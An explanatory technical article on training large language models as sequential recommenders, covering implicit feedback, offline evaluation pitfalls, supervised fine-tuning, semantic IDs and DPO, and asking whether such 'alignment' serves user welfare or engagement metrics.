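# Fine-tuning language models as recommender systems: methods, side effects and user welfare

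## What sequential recommendation is, and what alignment means in it

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items a person will see from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through, such as the next video in a feed or a row of products in a shop. Early systems relied largely on collaborative filtering, which suggests to one person what people with similar histories have liked. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates that work to the 1990s and the turn to neural networks to the mid-2010s. More recently, researchers and companies have used large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to make recommendations. They train these models with the methods that turn a raw language model into a helpful chatbot, and they often borrow the term "alignment" for the result. It is an open question whether this alignment benefits the people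 who receive the recommendations or only raises the usage measures that companies use to train and judge their systems.

### The task and its data

Sequential recommendation means predicting the next item a user will choose from the ordered list of items they chose before. Suppose a user named Ines watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *Aliens* and *Contact* on a streaming service, in that order, and then *Twelve Monkeys*. Given the first five titles, a recommender has to pick *Twelve Monkeys* from a list of 20 candidates. The other 19 are films she has not watched, including *Fargo*, *Toy Story* and *Gattaca*.

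Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, built almost exactly this test from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each history, they randomly drew 20 films the user had not interacted with and made sure the correct one was in the set. They write the goal as the preference $i_p \succ_u i_d$, meaning that for user $u$, the true next item $i_p$ must rank above every other candidate $i_d$.

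The data don't fully justify that symbol. Ines watched *Twelve Monkeys*, but she never said she preferred it to *Fargo*, and she may not have known that *Fargo* was available. Her history is implicit feedback, which companies infer from behaviour such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating, is something the user gives deliberately. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) describes implicit data as a natural by-product of what people do anyway, so services have far more of them. They are also harder to interpret. In the paper's example of a restaurant recommender for diners in New York and Las Vegas, a New Yorker who has never eaten at a particular Las Vegas restaurant probably hasn't rejected it.

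*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) turns the difficulty into a small equation. Let $Y$ be 1 if the user clicked an item, $O$ be 1 if the user had the item in front of them, and $R$ be 1 if the item is relevant to them. Then

$$Y = O \times R.$$

The log contains only $Y$, so when $Y$ is 0, it doesn't show whether the user saw the item and did not care for it or never saw it.

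What a user sees depends on an earlier recommender, an effect that *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls "previous model bias". If the old system detected Ines's taste for science fiction and filled her home page with it, her next choice will probably be science fiction too. A new model trained on her log therefore learns how she reacts to what the old model selected. People also tend to click whatever is near the top of a list, whether or not it suits them.

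Even $Y = 1$ does not necessarily mean that the person valued the item. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click an item only to learn more about it, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

### Scoring a recommender

The simplest score is the hit ratio, HR@K, which is the share of test cases in which the true item is among the first K items on the model's list. Suppose a model ranks *Gattaca* first for Ines, *Fargo* second and *Twelve Monkeys* third. Her case is a miss under HR@1 but a hit under HR@5. Many papers instead report recall, the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the list. The two scores are equal when each user has one true item, as *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) notes.

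Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, also gives credit for position. In the general form, which *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation* (2023) sets out, each relevant item in the top K contributes $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, and the total is then divided by the highest total possible. With a single true item at rank $r$ this shrinks to

$$\text{NDCG@}K = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \quad \text{if } r \le K, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

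NDCG gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third, so Ines's NDCG@5 is 0.5. Language models often answer with one title and no ranking, so Chen and colleagues reported HR@1 and left out NDCG. On their MovieLens test, SASRec, a neural recommender with no language model, reached an HR@1 of 0.34. It picked the right film about one time in three, compared with about one time in twenty for random guessing.

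A score like that is a poor guide to how often a real service would guess right, because a real service picks from the whole catalogue. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) calls testing against a few sampled items a common and severe flaw, since it makes it easier for the true item to rank highly. Suppose a model ranks the true item, *Twelve Monkeys*, 100th of the 1,682 films in the MovieLens set, which would put it far down any real home page. A random draw of 19 rivals will include none of the 99 better-ranked films about 31% of the time, and in those cases the model scores a perfect hit. According to the BERT4Rec study, sampling can also change which of two models scores higher, so we can't assume that it inflates all models' scores equally.

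All the evaluation described so far is offline. The researcher hides the end of each recorded history and checks whether the model can predict it, with no live users involved. An A/B test, by contrast, randomly assigns users of a running service to one of two versions and compares what they do. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline tests. They note that this practice assumes offline results predict performance with real users.

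Ines's case shows how the assumption can fail. A model that names *Gattaca* scores zero on HR@1 even if she would have enjoyed it more than the held-out film, because her response to *Gattaca* was never recorded. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) describes held-out choices as a proxy for unobserved true preferences. Some offline scores do predict online results, but confirming this requires an online experiment. In one on the German shopping site OTTO, *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) found that recall in the top 20, multiplied by a second metric designed for the purpose, strongly predicted units sold.

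Companies usually treat the A/B test as decisive, but *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that it can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than an offline comparison does. An offline comparison scores both algorithms on the same data, so the chance errors in the two scores tend to move together and partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. An A/B test uses two separate groups of users, so its errors don't cancel in this way. A more important limit, for the question of whom a recommender serves, is that an A/B test measures the outcome the company chose. If that outcome is minutes watched, the winning version is the one that people watched for longer.

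### Language models as recommenders

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software splits text. It assigns a probability to a whole sequence one token at a time:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A language model can act as a recommender by continuing a prompt that lists Ines's five films and asks for the sixth. The probability of *Twelve Monkeys* is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in its title, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Some systems replace titles with semantic IDs, short code sequences that stand for items. Pretraining on a large body of text sets the starting probabilities, so a model may connect *Alien* with *Aliens* before it has processed any viewing logs.

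Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues training the model on pairs of a prompt and a desired answer. Here the prompt is a user's history and the answer is the item the user chose next. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the recorded answer more probable. Chen and colleagues object that ranking also requires comparing items, but the SFT objective uses only the film Ines watched as its target and never compares it with the films she did not watch.

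Training on preferences or rewards uses comparisons or scores. For chatbots, people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model, which scores outputs, to those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to recommendation by taking the comparisons from the log. *Twelve Monkeys* would become the chosen answer and a randomly drawn film such as *Toy Story* the rejected one, even though no person had compared the two.

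Developers use language models for recommendation in three ways, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. In one, the language model only supplies features to another recommender, which does the ranking. *Taiji* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The language model takes a user's profile and 50 most recent interactions with advertisements and writes out reasoning about what the user may buy next. The advertising ranker then receives an encoded form of that output as extra input. The system has been live since May 2026, on a platform with more than 400 million daily users.

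In an LLM-based recommender, the language model itself names, generates or ranks the items, as in Ines's test, without the second system. In conversational recommendation, the user says what they want in ordinary language and the model replies the same way. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts conversation as a branch of LLM-based recommendation. That is reasonable as engineering, but conversational recommendation deserves its own name because the system produces arguments as well as items. Ines can ask it why she should watch *Gattaca*, and the answer may persuade her.

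It also matters whether a recommender started as a pretrained language model. A generative recommender, which produces an item token by token, can be built from one, or it can use the same architecture trained from scratch on behaviour logs. Hou and colleagues draw a similar line between approaches that build on pretrained language models and "large recommendation models", which scale up recommendation architectures with generative components. A pretrained language model has general knowledge, an ability to converse and often some safety training, all of which further training could damage. A model trained from scratch on clicks has none of these, and its success is not evidence that knowledge from text helps. Accounts of deployed systems tend not to distinguish the two. For instance, Wang and colleagues list ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus as industrial uses of language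 models without sorting them by origin.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

In most papers on LLM-based recommendation, aligning a model means making its outputs match users' recorded choices. Chen and colleagues call recommendation tasks "essentially user preference alignment tasks", where the preference is the item in the log. Li and colleagues are more open about whose goals alignment serves, writing that training directly on recommendation metrics or user feedback aligns a model's outputs "more closely with business goals".

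Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" has a different sense. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the common definition, that the system "is trying to do what" the human wants. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, brought this sense to recommender systems as the "recommender alignment problem", the problem of fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, likewise call on researchers to stop optimising for engagement and to design systems that benefit people. For users, alignment in this second sense means that the system serves their interests.

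The two senses would coincide if people saw all their options and always chose what was good for them. Relying on choices is still defensible, because behavioural data are plentiful and survey answers have their own faults, such as people's tendency to give replies that make them look good. But Ines might start *Twelve Monkeys* at midnight because it was at the top of the page, then wish the next morning that she had slept. A model that predicts her choice is aligned in the first sense, but the prediction alone gives no reason to call it aligned in the second.

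In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) define engagement as a set of user behaviours that occur in the normal use of a platform and are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or other parties. Engagement metrics, such as clicks, watch time and return visits, measure these behaviours. On this definition, engagement is a proxy, measured in place of value itself. Proxies tend to degrade once a system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Early recommenders optimised for clicks and so favoured clickbait. Designers responded with other measures, such as the time a reader stays on a page. Stray and colleagues (2021) warn that this kind of fix can create a new problem, since moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

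User welfare is how well the recommendations serve the person's own interests. People disagree about what settles that:

- **Considered preference:** the standard is what the person would endorse with good information and time to reflect, for example after looking over a month of their own viewing.
- **Reported satisfaction:** the standard is what the person says when asked, as when Facebook asked users whether a post was worth their time.
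- **Effects on life:** the standard is what changes for the person outside the service, in sleep, mood or friendships, whether or not they connect the change with the recommendations.

Ines might give the film five stars, regret starting it when she did, and be no worse off a week later. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) measures regret, which it defines as what the user lost by following a recommendation. Recommender research more often uses "regret" to mean what the platform lost by making a poor recommendation. Click logs don't directly measure a user's rating, regret or later well-being. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement the company's recommender adds but makes no precise claim about welfare, because the mechanisms that lead people to choose what the system recommends can have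 different welfare interpretations.

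## Turning items into text or tokens, and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, so a developer who wants it to recommend films must first decide how to represent each film as tokens. The obvious choice is the title, which lets the developer write Ines's history as an ordinary sentence that the model completes with a recommendation. But the model can get a title slightly wrong or invent one, and in a catalogue of a billion videos, many will share a title. Some developers therefore replace titles with short codes. With either notation, the first training stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the choices in the log.

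### Prompt, target and loss

Chen and colleagues build each prompt from the user's history, the candidate items and a description of the task. For Ines it could read:

> This user watched these films, in order: Alien, Blade Runner, The Terminator, Aliens, Contact. Which of the following will the user watch next? Fargo, Toy Story, Twelve Monkeys, Gattaca (and 16 more titles). Answer with the title only.

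The target is the text "Twelve Monkeys". Call the prompt $x$ and the title $y$, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{|y|}$. The SFT loss for this example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the title tokens before position $t$. Training lowers the sum of this loss over all examples. Chen and colleagues count only the title tokens, so the model gets no credit for reproducing the prompt.

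Suppose the title splits into three tokens, "Twelve", "Mon" and "keys", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.98. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 + 0.69 + 0.02, or about 3.0. If training raises the first probability to 0.20, the loss falls to about 2.3. Most of the loss comes from the first token because that is where the model has to choose between films, and by the third token it is only completing a title.

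The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded title. If the model favours *Gattaca*, which Ines might have loved, the loss is the same as if it had put that probability on gibberish. Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that SFT ignores the unchosen films. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of "Twelve" takes probability from the rest of the vocabulary, including the first tokens of other titles. But the loss doesn't single out the 19 films that Ines could have picked instead.

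Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SPRec* that models can recommend titles made of common tokens, such as those containing "the", too often, whatever the user's taste.

### Titles, matched titles and borrowed vectors

P5, an early system introduced in *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)* (2022), fine-tunes a pretrained language model on several recommendation tasks. It identifies items by number rather than title and places these IDs inside ordinary sentences. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023), Rajput, Mehta and colleagues object that the IDs are random and that P5 splits them with the model's ordinary tokenizer. Items 7391 and 7312 might then share the token "73" even if one is a western and the other a cartoon.

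In *TALLRec*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described items in words and asked the model only whether a user would like one new item. Their prompt lists films the user liked, films the user disliked and one new film, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". In the paper's example, the user liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars*, and the target answer for *Iron Man* is "No". The labels come from star ratings, with anything above 3 counted as a like. Ines's viewing log could not supply these labels because she never rated anything.

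They trained LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on one consumer graphics card. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made this practical. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 8 wide, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Before training on the film examples, they also tuned the model on general instructions, which helped with at most 128 recommendation examples.

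Later comparisons use the name TALLRec for a different task. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the model outputs the next title from a list of candidates. This version drops the user's stated opinion of an item and keeps only the fact that the user interacted with it.

A prompt can list 20 candidates only if something else has already chosen them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems*, removed the list. Their system, BIGRec, trains the model to write a title freely and then looks for the real item closest to it. For Ines the model might write "12 Monkeys", or the name of a sequel that nobody made. BIGRec turns the generated text into a vector $\mathbf{g}$, turns each real title into a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and ranks the whole catalogue by the distance

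$$D_i = \lVert \mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{g} \rVert_2.$$

The matching step makes every recommendation a real item and gives the user a ranked list instead of a single answer. It can also use outside information. When the researchers reduced the distances for popular films, accuracy on MovieLens rose, which suggests that the tuned model had not fully learned how popular each film was.

A title also leaves out which items the same people tend to choose. A conventional recommender stores this information in a vector for each item, learned from user behaviour alone. *LLaRA* (2023) uses a small trained layer to convert that vector into the language model's input format, then adds it to the prompt beside the title. Training starts with text-only prompts and gradually moves to prompts that include the vectors. For Ines, the model would receive the title "Contact" and a summary of how the film's viewers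 behave.

### Semantic IDs

Developers build semantic IDs so that similar items share codes. Rajput and colleagues introduced a system called TIGER, which recommends items by generating their semantic IDs. TIGER builds each ID from a description of the product, including its title, price, brand and category. A pretrained text encoder turns the description into 768 numbers, and a second network compresses these to 32. Residual quantisation then converts the 32 numbers into codes.

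The procedure is easy to follow with two numbers. Let the vector for *Twelve Monkeys* be (0.9, 0.4), and let there be two codebooks, each a numbered list of vectors:

| Code number | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.5) |

The nearest entry in the first codebook is (1, 0), so the first code is 1. Subtracting that entry leaves a residual of (−0.1, 0.4). The entry nearest to the residual in the second codebook is (0, 0.5), so the second code is 2 and the film's semantic ID is (1, 2). The two entries add up to (1, 0.5), which is about 0.14 away from the original vector. If the vector for *Gattaca* is (0.95, −0.3), the same steps give it the ID (1, 3). The two films share a first code because their descriptions are broadly alike, and the second code distinguishes them.

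In general, with $r_0$ as the starting vector and $e_{d,k}$ as entry $k$ of codebook $d$, each step computes

$$c_d = \arg\min_k \lVert r_d - e_{d,k} \rVert, \qquad r_{d+1} = r_d - e_{d,c_d}.$$

TIGER learns its codebooks by training a decoder to rebuild the original 768 numbers from the sum of the chosen entries. Its three codebooks have 256 entries each, so 768 stored vectors yield about 16.8 million combinations. Two products can still get the same three codes, so TIGER gives every product a fourth number to tell them apart. Among Amazon beauty products, the first code roughly corresponded to the broad category and the later codes to finer ones.

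*Where Reasoning Matters* (2026) calls such IDs hierarchical and contrasts them with parallel ones. Developers often make parallel IDs with product quantisation, which splits the vector into pieces and codes each piece separately, so no code refines the one before it.

Codes built from descriptions miss some of what viewers treat as similar. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes YouTube's system for selecting candidate videos, which adds a training term to make codes more similar for videos that people often watch together. Its codebooks start at 2,048 entries and halve in size at each level, because there is less left to describe each time.

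TIGER's generator has about 13 million parameters and starts from random weights, so it is a generative recommender but not an LLM-based one.

Other systems put the codes into a pretrained language model. *Adapting Large Language Models by Integrating Collaborative Semantics for Recommendation* (2023) does this with LLaMA-7B in a system called LC-Rec. The new code tokens have no learned meaning at first, so LC-Rec includes tuning tasks that link them to text. *Align3GR* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea at Kuaishou by giving users codes as well. Its model learns to predict a user's codes from a written profile and the profile from the codes.

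PLUM does most of this linking before SFT, during continued pre-training on about 260 billion tokens. Half the examples are watch histories, and half pair a video's codes with text such as its title, topics or speech transcript. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence of pre-training and SFT, then adds distillation, which is meant to preserve general ability, and reinforcement learning.

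### Codes that match no item

Suppose a system identifies each video by a sequence of three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. This allows $8{,}192^3$, or about $5.5 \times 10^{11}$, sequences. A catalogue of one billion videos would use less than 0.2% of them, so a model that picked codes at random would almost never produce the sequence of a real video.

Trained models do far better than that. He and colleagues report that under 5% of PLUM's generated sequences were invalid after SFT. A service can also prevent invalid sequences entirely with constrained decoding. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as masking, at each position, every token that is illegal given the tokens so far. In the small example above, if the model has written 1 and the only catalogue IDs that begin with 1 are (1, 2) and (1,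 3), the software sets the probability of the second code being 1 to zero.

The constraint guarantees that the item exists, but not that it is a good choice, and it can distort the ranking. Suppose the model gives 60% probability to a first code that only one film in the catalogue has, but gives that film's remaining codes a very low probability. If the software rescales the probabilities of the allowed codes to sum to one at each step, the film ends up with the full 60%.

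### What tuning changed in early tests

The table shows the model's HR@1 before and after SFT in Chen and colleagues' 2024 comparison, where each test had about 20 candidates.

| System | Goodreads (books) | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, untuned | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 with a recommendation prompt, untuned | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Best conventional recommender | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
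| TALLRec | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| LLaRA | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Untuned LLaMA2 gave a valid answer in only 34 to 44% of cases. Dividing its hits by its valid answers gives an accuracy of 6 to 10%, barely better than a random pick from the list, so bad formatting explains only part of the failure. After tuning, TALLRec gave valid answers in 93 to 98% of cases and chose correctly far more often, so SFT taught the model something about the task as well as the format.

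According to the paper's summary, conventional recommenders outperform untuned language models, but GPT-4 beat all three conventional recommenders on LastFM. GPT-4's knowledge of which artists resemble each other, learned from text alone, was evidently more useful for recommending music than data on the behaviour of some 1,200 listeners.

The base model mattered too. With the same SFT objective on LastFM, HR@1 was 0.16 for Pythia-2.8B, 0.60 for the first LLaMA-7B and 0.78 for Mistral-7B. Mistral and LLaMA are about the same size, so the gap between them came from something in their pretraining.

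These scores come from small tests. This version of MovieLens has 943 user histories, and a tenth of them, about 95 users, form the test set. One user changes the score by about a percentage point, so TALLRec (0.390) and the best conventional model (0.386) are effectively tied. The gaps on Goodreads and LastFM are harder to attribute to chance. But all these results come from tests in which the incorrect candidates were drawn at random. A language model can often reject such candidates by genre alone, which helps less when the alternatives are a thousand other science-fiction films.

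### Against conventional recommenders with full data

Small training sets bias comparisons in favour of language models even more than small candidate sets do. A conventional model such as SASRec starts with a random vector for every item and learns from users' behaviour which items belong together. In the original TALLRec experiments, Bao and colleagues trained every system on 16, 64 or 256 examples. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 256 film examples, TALLRec reached 0.72, while the conventional models scored between 0.52 and 0.54.

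It would be surprising if they had done better, because each example mentions 11 films, so 256 examples contain fewer than 3,000 mentions, or fewer than two per film in a catalogue of 1,682. The experiment shows that a language model can start with very little data, but not which system a streaming service with millions of histories should use.

The BIGRec experiments come closer to that case. Bao and colleagues ranked the entire catalogue, split the data by time, and trained the conventional models both on 1,024 examples and on all the available data. The full data had more than 7 million sequences for a larger MovieLens set and about 120,000 for Amazon video games. DROS in the table below is SASRec trained with a method designed to withstand shifts in the data.

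| System and training data | MovieLens HR@1 | MovieLens HR@10 | Games HR@1 | Games HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, 1,024 examples | 0.0023 | 0.0161 | 0.0009 | 0.0037 |
| DROS, 1,024 examples | 0.0022 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0027 |
| BIGRec, 1,024 examples | 0.0176 | 0.0366 | 0.0133 | 0.0329 |
| SASRec, full data | 0.0045 | 0.0606 | 0.0113 | 0.0275 |
| DROS, full data | 0.0087 | 0.0761 | 0.0156 | 0.0365 |
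| BIGRec, full data | not run | not run | 0.0221 | 0.0401 |

With 1,024 training examples, BIGRec, the language model, performs best in every comparison. In the full-data comparison on MovieLens, DROS finds the right film in its top ten about twice as often as BIGRec, though BIGRec still ranks it first about twice as often as DROS. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers considered it too expensive to train BIGRec on all of MovieLens.

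On the Games dataset, BIGRec and DROS both had the full data. In 5,000 test cases, BIGRec ranked the correct item in its top ten roughly 200 times and DROS 182 times, a difference that could be chance. BIGRec's lead in ranking the correct item first, about 110 times to 78, is less likely to be chance. DROS was marginally ahead in the top twenty.

The baseline's training also matters. DROS has the same architecture as SASRec here, yet its HR@1 on MovieLens is nearly twice as high. An improvement over SASRec alone may therefore be an improvement over a weak baseline. Average gains, such as LC-Rec's 25.5% over all its baselines, also need caution because they don't give the margin over the strongest baseline.

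Extra data helped the conventional models much more than it helped BIGRec. On Games, going from 1,024 examples to the full set raised BIGRec's HR@10 by about a fifth and DROS's more than thirteenfold. Bao and colleagues guess that the language model relies on information it has about the items' names and learns few of the statistics in the log. The MovieLens data is dense and dominated by popular films, so those statistics are very useful there.

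The two kinds of model also succeed on different cases. *Distillation Matters* (2024) compared them case by case on NDCG@20 and found BIGRec ahead in 67% of cases on a toys dataset, 54% on games and 41% on MovieLens. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, adding DROS's scores to BIGRec's matching step raised HR@10 on Games to 0.0478, higher than either model reached alone. This gain from combining the models fits the reasoning behind LLaRA.

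More recently, He and colleagues compared PLUM, which uses item codes, with YouTube's existing retrieval model, a heavily optimised system that relied on large tables of item vectors. They report substantial improvements over this model, which is a much stronger baseline than those in most academic papers. PLUM's network has about 100 times as many parameters outside those tables, but it learned from fewer examples, so training took a comparable amount of compute. Because the two systems differ in item codes and network size as well as pretraining, the improvements can't be attributed to knowledge from text alone.

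*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. It compared text-based recommenders and found that more advanced general-purpose models did not necessarily recommend better. This seems to conflict with Mistral's large lead on LastFM, but there the model only had to pick a familiar artist out of 20. Knowing the names helps a lot in such a test, but less with a catalogue of short videos that the pretraining text never mentioned.

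On this evidence, a language model does better than a conventional recommender when behaviour data are scarce, when item names carry a lot of information, or when only the first recommendation counts. A conventional recommender with plenty of data is still hard to beat on longer lists. PLUM suggests that a pretrained model can overcome this disadvantage at scale if it also trains on a lot of behaviour data.

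### Has the model seen the test?

The MovieLens, LastFM and Amazon review datasets were public for years before developers collected the web text used to train LLaMA, so a language model's pretraining data may include the test data. This problem doesn't arise with SASRec, which is trained from random weights.

In the simplest version of the problem, the model has memorised users' records. Untuned LLaMA2 gave about 4 right answers in 95 on MovieLens, which is weak evidence against memorisation, at least for that model and that prompt. Fine-tuning might still bring out memorised records that a plain prompt doesn't. Researchers can test for memorisation more directly by giving a model part of the original file and checking whether it continues the text word for word.

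Even after that check, the model could have a subtler advantage from pretraining on text written after users made their choices. Suppose a user chose *Twelve Monkeys* in 1997. By the time LLaMA's training began, the web contained decades of lists and reviews that mention the film alongside *Blade Runner*. A split by time, like the one in the BIGRec experiments, keeps later choices out of the fine-tuning data but can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. This knowledge is useful to a company recommending old films. But it won't exist for a film that came out last week, so a MovieLens score may overstate how well the model handles new releases. Private logs from after the model's pretraining avoid the problem, though outsiders can't check results that rely on them.

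### The most that SFT can learn

Gao and colleagues write the SFT objective in a form that shows what the model is heading for. Let $p_{\mathcal{D}}(y \mid x)$ be the share of cases in the log in which users with history $x$ chose item $y$. Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising a measure of the gap between that distribution and the model's own:

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}} = \arg\min_{\pi_\theta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\mathcal{D}}(y \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big).$$

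The gap is zero only when the two distributions match. With unlimited data and perfect training, a flexible enough SFT model would recommend each item as often as people with the same history chose it.

Those choices depended on what an earlier system displayed. For example, the old recommender might have shown *Twelve Monkeys* to 80 of 100 people with Ines's history, of whom 20 watched it, and *Gattaca* to 10, of whom 5 watched it. A model trained perfectly on these viewings will favour *Twelve Monkeys* by four to one, even though people shown *Gattaca* were twice as likely to watch it. SFT can't correct for this unless the developer supplies a record of what each person was shown.

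Real models don't reach this optimum. A pretrained model has learned associations that aren't in the log, and because items share words or codes, it can recommend a film that no one in the training data watched. It also learns the log's statistics slowly, which is a weakness on tests that reward matching the log but may make it reproduce the old recommender's patterns less closely. How far tuned models still lean towards popular items is a separate empirical question.

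A developer can change the target by giving some choices more weight than others. PLUM's loss multiplies each clicked video's term by a handcrafted reward $r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} r(\text{user}, v_{\text{click}}) \cdot \log P(\text{sid}_t \mid \text{context}, \text{history}, \text{sid}_{<t}),$$

where $\text{sid}_t$ is the $t$-th code of the video. In practice YouTube saves computation by sampling examples according to their reward and then weighting the sampled ones equally. He and colleagues describe the reward as a signal that aligns with user experience. Whether it does depends on what goes into $r$. If the company built it from watch time, SFT would lean towards videos that hold people longest, while a reward built from survey answers would lean towards videos people were glad to have seen. Either way, the weight applies only to videos that someone clicked, so it adds no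 direct evidence about the ones that the earlier system never showed.

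## Preference optimisation with chosen and rejected items

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a film to make more probable, but no film to rank lower. Suppose two models each give *Twelve Monkeys*, the correct next film for Ines, a probability of 0.30. The first gives *Gattaca* 0.40. The second spreads the remaining 0.70 evenly over the 19 other candidates, at about 0.04 each. Both have an SFT loss of 1.20, but the first recommends the wrong film.

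In preference optimisation, each training example contains a chosen item, which the user picked next, and at least one rejected item, which the model should learn to rank below it. Most researchers use direct preference optimisation (DPO). A viewing log contains no comparisons between items, so researchers have to decide which items count as rejected.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for answering prompt $x$ with title $y$, meaning how much the user wants that film. The older method, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

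$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model. The second term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement.

This problem has an exact solution. Expanding the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

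$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model multiplies each title's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

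Suppose the SFT model gives *Twelve Monkeys* a probability of 0.2 and *Gattaca* 0.3, and the reward for *Twelve Monkeys* is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best model makes *Twelve Monkeys* 1.8 times as likely as *Gattaca*. With $\beta = 5$, *Gattaca* is still more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, *Twelve Monkeys* is about 15,000 times as likely. A small $\beta$ therefore lets a modest difference in reward override what the model learned in SFT, while a large $\beta$ leaves the SFT model nearly unchanged.

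DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the first term on the right gives the implicit reward $\hat r(y)$. This reward is positive if training has made the title $y$ more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable.

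To connect rewards with choices, DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chosen title $y_w$ beats the rejected title $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. That is convenient, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible output. The loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

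$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) \big).$$

Training needs only the probabilities of two titles under two copies of the model. The loss depends only on how the chosen title's probability changes relative to the rejected title's, so it can fall even when the chosen title becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, if the chosen title, *Twelve Monkeys*, drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected title, *Gattaca*, drops from 0.10 to 0.02, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which may include a third film or text that isn't a title.

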